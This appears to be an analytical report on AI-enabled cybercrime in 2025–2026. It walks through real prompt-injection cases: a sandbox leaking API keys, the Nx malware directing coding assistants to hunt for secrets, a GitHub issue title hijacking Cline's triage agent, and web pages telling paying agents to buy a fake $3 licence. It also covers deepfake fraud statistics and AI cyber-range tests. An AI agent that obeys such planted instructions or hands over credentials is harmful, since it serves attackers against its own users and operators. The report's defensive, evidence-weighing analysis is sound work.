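Failed attempts are probably far more common than these few examples suggest. The group targeted thousands of companies, according to the indictment described in CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*. The six victims with published losses lost an average of $5.3 million. If the other victims lost about as much, roughly 24 companies paid. The number would be higher if the published losses were among the larger ones, but probably no more than a few per cent of the targets paid. Many of the rest may have ignored the first message, before any deepfake appeared.

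## Prompt injection by real attackers

Prompt injection can make an AI agent carry out a stranger's orders, much as a deepfake can deceive an employee into doing so. Deepfake fraud usually leaves a record of a bank transfer, but a successful injection may leave only a log of actions the agent had permission to take. Few injections by real attackers have a confirmed victim. In the confirmed cases, attackers stole credentials from automated systems that companies had set up to test or develop software.

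### GTG-50020 and the testing environment

According to Anthropic, GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, started with ordinary data theft. The attacker broke into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms, took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim, and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it from the victim or from buyers on criminal forums.

The criminal then turned to AI companies. One of them ran an automated evaluation sandbox, an environment for running tests in isolation from the company's other systems. The sandbox held credentials, including the keys that the company's live services used to access several AI providers. GTG-50020 planted instructions in the sandbox that caused it to reveal the credentials. Isolation did not help, because the keys also worked outside the sandbox. A test environment probably had no need for live keys, so this was also a failure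 of least privilege.

The attacker's software switched automatically to the stolen keys. A follow-on campaign from the same servers then targeted roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The attacker reused one working path against every target with small changes. A person set the scope for each target, but some agents looked for flaws in live web applications and exploited them unsupervised.

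The thirty companies were targets, and Anthropic does not report how many of them lost anything. It describes the techniques only as "similar", so some of the attacks may have relied on ordinary software flaws rather than planted instructions. The confirmed damage from injection is therefore limited to the theft of one company's credentials.

The attacker tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. Anthropic says that every stolen key came from a customer's environment and that the attacker never got into Anthropic's systems. The company has an interest in this being true, and nobody else can check it. Anthropic published indicators of compromise, but these can't confirm what happened inside the sandbox.

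Anthropic calls the case the clearest demonstration so far that criminals are deliberately targeting the AI supply chain, meaning the companies and services between a model's developer and its users. The attacker's goal is stronger evidence of this than the theft, because someone who only wanted free computing power could have stopped after stealing the first set of keys.

### Keys stolen through AI gateways

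Anthropic also saw several attackers use prompt injection against services built on LiteLLM, an AI gateway. A gateway passes an application's requests to different AI providers, so it needs a key for each. The attackers got the services to reveal these keys, which criminals can resell or use for their own attacks. A gateway mostly forwards text, so an agent in the surrounding service presumably followed the injected instructions.

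Anthropic lists prompt injection against LiteLLM and OpenClaw, a free AI agent, among the routine methods of opportunistic criminals, along with searching public code for exposed passwords. It gives no dates, names or number of victims. The listing suggests there have been more such thefts than the named cases, but a passing mention is weak evidence.

### Three attacks through trusted software

A software supply-chain attack reaches its victims through a program they already trust. Three well-known attacks of this kind between July 2025 and February 2026 involved AI coding assistants, and people often call all three prompt injection. The term fits the attack on Cline, in which an agent followed instructions in a stranger's text.

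The attacks on Amazon Q and Nx were closer to malware that calls an AI. Attackers got malicious code into a program, and the code then sent instructions to an AI assistant on the victim's computer, or tried to. These instructions technically fit the definition of prompt injection, since the attackers had no authority to give them. But they arrived the same way as the owner's instructions, so the attack did not depend on the assistant mistaking data for an instruction. Even a model that never followed instructions in web pages or e-mails might have followed these. The malware was also already running on the computer and could have done harm without any AI.

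#### Amazon Q

TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* reports that on 13 July 2025 a GitHub user called lkmanka58 added a data-wiping prompt to the code of Amazon Q's extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that an access token in Amazon's build system had inappropriate permissions. The attacker used it to change the extension's public code, and the change went automatically into the next release.

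The prompt was disguised as a maintenance task. CyberInsider reports that Amazon released the altered version of the extension on 17 July and replaced it on 19 July, after thousands of users had downloaded it. The article's figure of more than 950,000 is for all installations of the extension.

AWS says a syntax error prevented the code from running. According to Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands*, some researchers reported that the code ran but did no damage. In either case, no loss has been confirmed, and the attack failed because of the attacker's mistake after Amazon's checks had let the code through.

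#### Nx

The attack on Nx, a popular tool for building software, began in late August 2025 and did far more damage. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* traces it to a stolen token for publishing Nx packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. The attacker, whom nobody has publicly identified, released altered versions of the packages with malware that collected credentials and posted them publicly on the victims' own GitHub accounts.

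The malware also looked for the AI assistants Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it had the assistant search the computer for files likely to contain secrets, without asking for permission. Such an assistant can typically read most of what its user can, so in principle the malware could use it to search most of the user's files.

GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack* (2025) counted 2,349 distinct secrets from 1,079 systems, about half of them still valid when the company checked. Wiz counted more than 1,700 users with leaked secrets. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private code public. GitGuardian found 10,767 repositories exposed this way, and Wiz found more than 6,700. The counts may differ so much because GitHub was deleting the evidence while both companies were collecting it.

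The AI assistants were responsible for very little of this. The conventional part of the malware took most of the credentials. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in more than 20,000 leaked files and saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency.

Both companies found that the AI step usually failed. GitGuardian found that the malware called an assistant on 366 systems and got the list of files it requested on only 95 of them (26%). Wiz estimates that the assistants helped to take data in under a quarter of cases. Refusals, which GitGuardian emphasises, explain only part of the failure. In Wiz's sample, Claude refused almost a quarter of the time and Gemini less often. Some assistants had run out of credit or had no working login. Others searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

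The attacker rewrote the prompt twice during the attack, and one of the changes led to more refusals. Safety's *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack* tested the prompts and also found that they were not very effective and that results depended on which assistant the victim had installed. So although the Nx attack involved serious credential theft, it is a poor example of what a hijacked assistant can do.

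#### Cline

In December 2025, the developers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, set up an agent based on Claude to sort the issues, or problem reports, that anyone can post on the project's GitHub page. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says the agent could run commands on the machine it worked on, so a stranger could put instructions in an issue's title and the agent might carry them out. The agent could not change Cline's code, but it shared temporary storage with the process that published new versions, and an attacker could use that storage to reach the publishing credentials.

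Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness on 1 January 2026 and got no answer. In a statement quoted by the AI Incident Database, he said he had tested it only on a copy of the project. That copy was public, and Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found that a user called glthub-actions had taken Khan's method from it and used it against the real project on 27 January. The attacker closed the issue about five minutes later and changed its title.

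Khan went public on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within half an hour, but while replacing its credentials it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which stayed available for about eight hours. The altered version installed OpenClaw on users' computers without asking them.

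LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The number of developer machines could be lower, because one developer can download a package several times and automated systems download packages too. Cline found no malicious code in the release and no theft of user data, and described the effect on users as low. Bargury's objection to the low rating is reasonable, because someone with the same token could have sent out malware.

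Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter making a demonstration. The added software was harmless, and a day earlier the same account had tried a different attack on a test project that invited such attempts. That would make the motive milder than in the other cases, but neither Cline nor its users had consented. The claim that one person carried out both the January injection and the February release is also an inference. Cline says only that a "third party" used the token, and Bargury, who investigated with the help of an AI tool, could not recover the attacker's deleted scripts.

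Despite these gaps, Cline is the best-documented case of prompt injection in the strict sense. The planted text is preserved in a public archive, and the victim has confirmed what the agent could do and which credential was exposed. For GTG-50020, outsiders have only Anthropic's account.

### Instructions planted on the open web

An attacker can put instructions on a web page for any agent that reads it, without choosing a specific target. Several companies searched for such pages in 2026.

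In March, Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, reported on pages in the data collected by the company's security products. Google published a study in April based on Common Crawl, a public archive of the English-speaking web. In July, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* examined two campaigns in detail.

| Study | What it examined | Malicious share | Whether an agent obeyed |
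|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages each | No figure; a "small number" aimed at stealing data | Not tested |
| Unit 42 | Pages in the company's telemetry, number not given | About 38% in named categories rated high or critical | No confirmed success against the ad-checking systems in its main case |
| Zscaler | Two campaigns, with 11 listed websites | All, because Zscaler selected them as malicious | Only in Zscaler's own sandbox |

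Google first searched for common phrases from known injections. Most of the matches were articles and teaching material about prompt injection, so Google used its Gemini model to pick out texts that looked out of place, and people checked the results. Many of the remaining instructions were pranks, such as getting an assistant to change its tone. Others were meant to promote a business, add context to AI summaries or keep agents away. One site's instructions were meant to lure unwanted agents to a page that never finishes loading.

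The malicious examples were mostly crude attempts to steal data or delete the user's files. Google thought the destructive ones were mainly experiments or pranks by individual site owners. It did not find a significant number of attacks using the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

Google found that malicious detections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Without the underlying counts, this could mean an increase from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The study also excludes most social media and all private e-mail, and its first step misses injections with unusual wording. It is therefore good evidence that crude injections are common enough to find, but weak evidence about skilled attackers, who would avoid well-known phrases.

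Unit 42's results look more alarming. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make an AI produce irrelevant output, but 14.2% of the injections aimed to destroy data, 8.1% to promote malicious sites and 6.2% to obtain unauthorised payments. Attempts to get past content moderation were 9.5% in the report's text and 5.5% in its chart. The higher figure is probably correct because it brings the chart's total close to 100%. Using that figure, the four aims other than irrelevant output total about 38%.

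However, Unit 42 rates an injection by the harm it would do if an agent obeyed it, which is weak evidence of who wrote it. One of its "critical" examples is a destructive command hidden on a website, apparently to punish AI systems for copying the site's content. Google would probably have classed some of these injections as pranks. The 38% figure is therefore better read as the share of injections with dangerous wording than as the share that criminals placed.

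At least one of Unit 42's cases was clearly part of a fraud. A page advertising "military glasses", with a fake discount and fake customer comments, contained 24 attempts to make an AI advertising reviewer approve it. Unit 42 reported it in December 2025 as the first known case of its kind, but knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a deployed reviewer. Other pages contained prompts meant to make agents donate money, subscribe to a service or send $5,000 through PayPal, though Unit 42 does not report that anyone paid.

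In April, Forcepoint, another security company, described ten more planted instructions aimed at fraud, data destruction and API key theft, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*.

### The three-dollar licence

Zscaler found two campaigns with web pages aimed at AI agents that can make payments. In one, a page posed as documentation for a Python software library and told agents they needed a $3 developer licence to fix an error. Agents could pay by card or with about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, and the page then displayed a fake key. The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told AI systems to treat the imitation as the official site.

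Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit and ran it with 26 models, four of which paid for the licence. Two models accepted the false DeBank site in some conditions, but no model did when it could also see the real one. Zscaler calls these results "measurable real-world impact", which is misleading because the test was its own and involved no real money.

The best place to look for evidence of real victims is the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. It had received payments, but they were larger than the licence price, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier attacks. Even a payment matching the price would not prove that an agent had followed the injected instructions, because the page offered the same licence to human visitors.

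The licence scam may not have been mainly a way to make money. Zscaler linked it to ten sites with very different bait, including running shoes, restaurant bookings and visa applications. A criminal trying out ideas might do this, but so might someone studying which bait works. The running-shoe site is also on Unit 42's list, so adding up the companies' findings would count some pages twice.

One report of the licence scam presents test results as real losses. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, says that the campaigns resulted in "financial losses", but Zscaler had not reported any. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) correctly describes the payments as results from Zscaler's sandbox. Anyone counting incidents from the OECD entry alone would record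 a loss that nobody has confirmed.

### Injection tools for sale

Criminals can now rent software that writes prompt injections. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* found subscriptions sold on closed forums from about $150 a month, with generators for e-mails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. In August, Underhill (2026) reported on this trade in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*.

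The calendar tool is the most worrying of these because it may need no action from the victim. Some calendar programs add an invitation before the recipient accepts it, and an assistant that summarises the day's meetings then reads the planted text. The sellers are also working on injections in online advertisements, which could put the text on websites the attacker does not control.

The advertisements show that sellers expect to find customers, but not that the products work. Proofpoint describes the methods as experimental and doubts that agents would read the hidden text in one of the PDF examples as the seller intended. It had not seen criminals use e-mail injection regularly or on a large scale. Forum sellers have a strong incentive to exaggerate, and Proofpoint has some incentive to take their claims seriously because it sells e-mail security.

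### Many planted instructions and few confirmed losses

None of the web studies identified an agent that had obeyed instructions planted in a web page outside a test. In the confirmed thefts, GTG-50020 and Cline's attacker each chose a specific automated system that took in text from outsiders and had access to valuable credentials. The known damage therefore comes from targeted attacks, which differ from the injections that web scans mostly count, left for any agent that happens to visit.

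One explanation for the gap is that most attacks on the web are weak. Google's findings support this, as does Unit 42's finding that 37.8% of the injections were in plain text that visitors could see. Criminals may have little reason to try harder. Proofpoint suspects they have not changed their methods because deceiving people still works so well. An agent that can only summarise a page also has little worth stealing.

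Another possibility is that defences are working. Most models in Zscaler's test did not pay, and some assistants refused to help the Nx malware. But we can't tell from a failed attack whether the attack was weak or the defence strong, since the same prompt might have worked on an older model. Cline's agent ran on a model from a leading developer, and it was still unsafe to let strangers' text reach it while it could run commands.

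Losses may also be going unnoticed or unreported. Unit 42 admits that defenders have limited insight into which techniques succeed. Scanners find the planted text, but only the agent's operator can see what the agent did after reading it. Anthropic learned about GTG-50020 because the attacker was using Claude, and Cline's injection became public only after the altered release. Even in the much more conspicuous Nx attack, the vast majority of the more than 50 large organisations that Wiz notified said they had not known they were affected.

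Weak attacks probably explain most of the lack of confirmed payments. A missing $5,000 is hard to overlook, and although a $3 charge is easy to miss, a criminal would need a great many of them to make much money. The lack of confirmed payments is therefore fair evidence that such payments were rare up to the summer of 2026. Poor detection better explains the small number of known credential thefts, because a copied key still works for its owner, so that number is not good evidence that few keys have been stolen.

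## Measurements of AI-assisted intrusion

Case reports show what some attackers have done with AI, but not how common AI-assisted intrusion is or how fast it is growing. Several organisations have tried to measure it by counting banned accounts, exploited software flaws or successful attacks on simulated networks. None of these counts directly measures AI-assisted intrusions, and some of the results seem to contradict each other.

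### The 832 banned accounts

The Anthropic study that exposed the gap in ATT&CK is also a rare attempt to count what attackers ask a model to do. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards or investigators found them. Guru and colleagues summarised what each account had done and extracted 13,873 observations of attack techniques from the summaries. They used only accounts with enough detail for this, so the study doesn't cover every attacker who used Claude, or even every one that Anthropic caught.

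Most of these attackers used Claude for preparation. Claude helped 574 of the 832 (69%) develop capabilities, nearly always malware, and almost 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from machine to machine inside a network. This pattern changed little between the two halves of the year, and the median attacker used Claude for 16 techniques in each. Campaigns like GTG-1002, in which Claude worked inside victims' networks, were therefore unusual even among the attackers Anthropic caught.

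The 6.5% figure could be low even if models are good at this work and attackers want help with it, because many would-be intruders never get into a network. Anthropic also presumably bans some accounts while their owners are still writing malware, so those people can't use Claude for the later stages. The way the study selected cases may distort other results too. About 80% of the attackers used the coding agent Claude Code, but an agent's logs probably contain more detail than a short chat, so its users were more likely to qualify for the study.

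### A risk score that adds

Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100 that combines the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. Security teams traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks any one of them will fail. Guru and colleagues added their components instead, to identify accounts that deserved attention, including those that had not yet harmed anyone.

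A simplified example shows the difference. Suppose each component is scored from 0 to 10:

| Invented account | Threat profile | Model's contribution | Impact | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote working malware with Claude, no known victim | 8 | 9 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Made a clumsy attempt with a little help | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Experienced thief who had Claude translate one e-mail | 9 | 1 | 7 | 17 | 63 |

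Multiplication ranks the malware writer last, which doesn't help someone trying to stop the malware before it spreads. Addition ranks the malware writer well above the clumsy attacker, but it gives the thief the same score as the malware writer, even though Claude hardly helped the thief. A high total therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AI made much difference. Guru and colleagues describe the score as a measure of how concerning a case is, not a prediction that an attack will succeed.

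They also checked how much the attacker's own skill mattered. After they removed technical skill from the score, the correlation between skill and the rest of the score was only 0.28, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in it. Less skilled people could evidently get worrying help from Claude, though this again depends on what Anthropic considers worrying.

### From 33.5% to 56.1%

The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing and that their activity is becoming riskier. The first conclusion doesn't follow from this figure, because the share can rise while the total number of accounts falls.

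The second is more plausible, but better detection could produce the same rise. Suppose that 300 higher-risk and 600 low-risk attackers used Claude in each half-year, and that their behaviour never changed. If Anthropic caught a third of each group in the first half-year, 100 of the 300 banned accounts, or 33%, would be higher-risk. If it then caught 250 higher-risk and 200 low-risk attackers in the second, the higher-risk share would be 56%.

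Better detection could explain the whole rise only if Anthropic's detection of higher-risk attackers had improved by a factor of about two and a half relative to its detection of the rest. That is a large improvement for half a year, so detection probably explains only part of the rise. Guru and colleagues accept that it may have contributed. Anthropic has since adjusted its classifiers to catch the highest-risk users, which will make a repeat of the study harder to compare with this one.

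The attackers' recorded behaviour changed much less than their risk scores. Between the two halves, the use of Claude to find accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9% and its use for automated data theft by 6.2%, while capability development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. These changes fit a move from preparation to live intrusions, but Guru and colleagues call the shift "subtle". Risk may have jumped more partly because roughly half the accounts fell on each side of the medium-risk line. Many were probably close to it, so a small change in scores could move a large number across. The study is fair evidence that some attackers moved towards riskier work, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how many.

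### Breaches and zero-days

The telecommunications company Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* starts from the victims, compiling breaches investigated by Verizon's own staff and by outside contributors. Like other investigators' records, these seldom show what AI did in an attack. For the 2026 edition, Verizon worked with Anthropic and included some results from the study of banned accounts. Where the two reports agree on attackers' use of AI, they may be relying on the same accounts, so their agreement should not count as independent confirmation.

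Google Threat Intelligence Group counts exploited zero-days independently of Anthropic. It includes a flaw if someone maliciously exploited it before a fix was publicly available. Otto reports that Google counted 22 in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. Paganini (2026), in *Google GTIG*, gives yearly totals of 100 for 2023, 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025, so the August count was almost a quarter of the 2025 total.

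One month is a short period, and zero-days don't occur independently, because a single well-equipped group can use several in one campaign. Google also revises its counts as it learns of older incidents, and warns that the counts may not include every exploited flaw.

Even a lasting rise in the monthly total would not show that attackers were finding the flaws with AI, because the definition depends on when an attack happened, not how the attacker found the flaw. Defenders also use AI, which may help them notice exploitation they would once have missed. Their search for flaws could even encourage attacks, because an attacker who has been saving a zero-day may use it before someone fixes it. In the case Google described in May, investigators had a script whose style suggested AI, but a monthly total contains no such evidence about individual flaws.

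Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) concludes that AI is "measurably changing" the pace at which people discover and exploit flaws. That is likely, given how much better models have become at finding flaws, but the zero-day count alone can't separate AI's effect on attackers from its effect on defenders.

### The PHP flaws as a test of speed

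On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by much of the web, released fixes for two critical flaws. Attackers could use the fixes to find the flaws, as exploit_agent does, so the release was a test of how fast they could do this with AI.

According to Otto, hundreds of purported exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and Google thought they were probably AI-generated. The number is therefore better evidence of how easily people can now produce something that looks like an exploit than of how quickly they can produce one that works. Some of the people posting them may only have wanted attention. Exploits that don't work still take up defenders' time, because somebody has to check them.

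Some attackers succeeded quickly. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports that attackers used PHP2Shell, a set of flaws, against a European government body before the end of October. They reached password hashes (scrambled copies of passwords) and the secrets used for two-factor authentication. The attack showed signs of agentic AI.

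The Hacker News also reports continuing attempts to exploit the flaws and suspected North Korean scanning around the world. Scanning only finds machines that may be vulnerable, so it doesn't show how many break-ins followed. Some attackers may have learned of the flaws before the fixes came out, so this case isn't a reliable measure of their speed. It is also hard to tell how much time AI saved without comparable figures for a similar flaw from a few years ago.

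### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, runs its own tests of AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It records how far each model gets without human help.

One range, The Last Ones, represents a small company's network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

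A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a range with industrial control systems that the earlier version had failed to complete. The first solutions of Cooling Tower are stronger evidence of progress than the higher success count, because with only ten attempts per version, chance could account for much of that increase.

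AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. But only six of the tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tasks had become too easy to show how good the best models were.

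#### Zero Energy

AISI's earlier ranges contained weaknesses for the models to find. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, as a network with no deliberate way in. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review the security design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the aim was to test whether models could find and use an attack path of their own.

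AISI's cyber range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate corporate, management and research sections, with protections that include endpoint security software and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The models began with access to the network but no credentials for its Windows systems. They had to gain administrative control of the research section without hints from AISI.

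| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 runs that finished |
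| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer". GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, or about $11 an hour. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429.

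The models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Most of the attacks that governments reported in the autumn relied on familiar weaknesses, but Zero Energy shows that the best models can also get through a network without obvious ones.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all twelve attempts, but it might not always succeed. A model that solved the range 80% of the time would still have about a 7% chance of twelve successes in a row. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and the difference between the two models is far too large to be luck.

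#### How realistic the range was

Some features of Zero Energy made the attack easier than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones, so the test is weaker evidence about initial entry than about the later stages. AISI also turned off a Windows feature that protects credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

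Other features may have made the network harder to attack. Real attackers benefit from users they can deceive and old machines that have been forgotten, but this network was small and new and had neither. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations now use and which can introduce their own weaknesses. It is therefore unclear whether a typical company would be easier or harder to attack.

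Most importantly, neither range had an active defender. Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding to them. The Last Ones had no defensive tools, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts. Such ranges can show that a model can find a way in, but not whether security staff would notice the attempt and stop it. The median run took 15 hours, which would have given staff time to act if they had been on duty and something had alerted them.

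*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested part of this by adding AI defenders that secured the systems, watched for intruders and responded to them. The attacking agent's success rate fell to between 0 and 55%, depending on the scenario. This is encouraging, but the work dates from April, well before the GPT-6 models, and involved the security company Alias Robotics. The wide range suggests that the result depended heavily on the network. According to Martin, David Chismon of the NCSC has warned that autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on, and expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

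In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI stresses that it had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards. A criminal with an ordinary account would first have to get past them. The safeguards on commercial models matter less once a freely downloadable model is equally capable, because its users can run it on their own machines. In AISI's tests on 70 of its narrower tasks, the freely downloadable model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best commercial models released four months earlier. Nobody has shown that the gap is equally short for attacks on whole networks. If it is, criminals could have a freely available equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra in 2027.

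NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by Peter Haigh, argues that progress in the leading models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. Organisations can reasonably plan on that basis.

### The NCSC's two statements in November

The NCSC made two statements in November that are hard to reconcile. On the 3rd, when it published its annual review, British officials pointed to a surge in newly discovered software flaws but had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). On the 24th, the agency reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

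Timing explains some of this, because an annual review takes weeks to write and approve and may have been finished before reports of many of the autumn's incidents came in.

The first statement was also about exploitation in general, while the second was about attacks that use AI. If criminals use agents for work they used to do themselves, AI-assisted attacks will rise even if the total stays the same. The word "corresponding" also allows for a smaller rise in exploitation. Linux developers alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month, and exploitation could have grown considerably without keeping pace with those fixes.

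Google's figures are compatible with both statements. Twenty-two zero-days in a month is alarming for the companies whose software has the flaws. But even state-linked attackers often exploit flaws that already have a fix, according to the NCSC, so zero-day attacks could double without much effect on the total number of attacks.

The NCSC's second statement is better evidence about the autumn because it is more recent and is based on incidents that organisations in several sectors reported. It doesn't show how many additional break-ins AI caused. To measure that, the agency would have to publish the number of incidents with and without AI for the same months, and investigators would need a consistent way to tell the two kinds apart.

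## Complaint figures and loss estimates for deepfake fraud

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which takes complaints from the public, first labelled those related to AI in 2025. This is the closest thing to a national count of deepfake frauds, but the label covers much more than deepfakes and misses any fake that the victim didn't notice. Of two much larger figures, $6.3 billion comes from multiplying this count and $40 billion comes from a forecast of fraud as a whole.

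### The FBI's count for 2025

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893,346,472, out of a total of 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses. That is about 2.2% of complaints and 4.3% of losses. The FBI did not label complaints as AI-related in earlier years, so there are no earlier figures to compare these with.

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. Business e-mail compromise, in which criminals trick a company into sending them money, is the category closest to the Arup case and accounts for only 3%. The roughly $5 million lost to distress calls from supposed relatives is counted under confidence and romance fraud.

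| Type of fraud | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Mean AI-related loss | Mean loss, all complaints of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Business e-mail compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $224,100 | $123,000 |
| Technical support | 574 | $19.5 million | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0 million | $30,400 | $40,100 |
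| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | $18,200 | $14,700 |
| All complaints, including other types | 22,364 | $893.3 million | $39,900 | $20,700 |

The $12.6 million in employment fraud losses probably came mostly from job seekers, not from companies that interviewed an impostor. The FBI discusses the figure alongside impostors who use altered voices in job interviews, but defines employment fraud as a crime against someone who believes they have a job and loses money.

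The FBI's 2025 figure for AI-related business e-mail compromise looks low. The group charged in Manhattan allegedly took an average of about $77 million a year ($129 million in total), more than twice that figure. Some of the victims were foreign, and the losses may have been uneven over time, but some companies probably never complained to the center or complained without mentioning AI.

### Why the average loss is higher

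The mean AI-related loss is nearly $40,000, compared with $20,700 for all complaints. The two groups contain different kinds of fraud, so this gap doesn't show that AI makes a fraud twice as costly. At least 19% of the AI-related complaints were about investment fraud, compared with 7% of all complaints, and investment fraud causes large losses with or without AI. Phishing and spoofing, with a mean loss of about $1,100, made up 19% of all complaints but about 4% of the AI-related ones.

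The FBI's tables allow a rough correction for this. They give a crime type for 13,496 of the AI-related complaints, which had a mean loss of about $59,000. The mean for all complaints with a listed type was about $26,000. If each AI-related complaint had involved the average loss for its type, the mean would have been about $49,000. The mix of crime types therefore explains most of the difference, and AI-related losses were about 20% higher than expected from that mix.

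Even the remaining 20% may not be an effect of AI. Someone who has lost their savings has more reason to investigate and write a detailed complaint, so a large loss may itself make a mention of AI more likely. Criminals may also put more effort into rich targets. In romance and technical support fraud, by contrast, the AI-related losses were about a quarter smaller than average.

### What counts as AI-related

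The FBI's label means that the complaint refers to AI. That covers cloned voices and fake videos, but also e-mails, profiles and conversations written by a chatbot. In investment fraud, the FBI describes both celebrity deepfakes and thousands of different AI-generated conversations with potential victims, but it doesn't give separate losses for the two. Nobody can work out from its report how much of the $893 million involved a deepfake.

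Under this definition, a complaint could qualify even if the criminals used no AI. They might have advertised a fake "AI trading" program, or the victim might have wrongly suspected a cloned voice. Because some of the complaints may not belong in the $893 million figure, it isn't strictly "a floor, not a ceiling", as SecureWorld calls it. The true loss is still probably higher, because some fakes go unnoticed.

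The FBI notes that investment fraud as a whole cost more than $8 billion, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The totals alone don't establish this, since much of the remaining loss may have involved no AI, but it is plausible because a well-written message from a chatbot looks like any other.

People aged 60 and over mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints, a lower rate than for complainants overall. Criminals may use AI against older people less often, or older people may be less likely to recognise it. Their AI-related complaints still accounted for 39% of AI-related losses.

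### From $893 million to $6.3 billion

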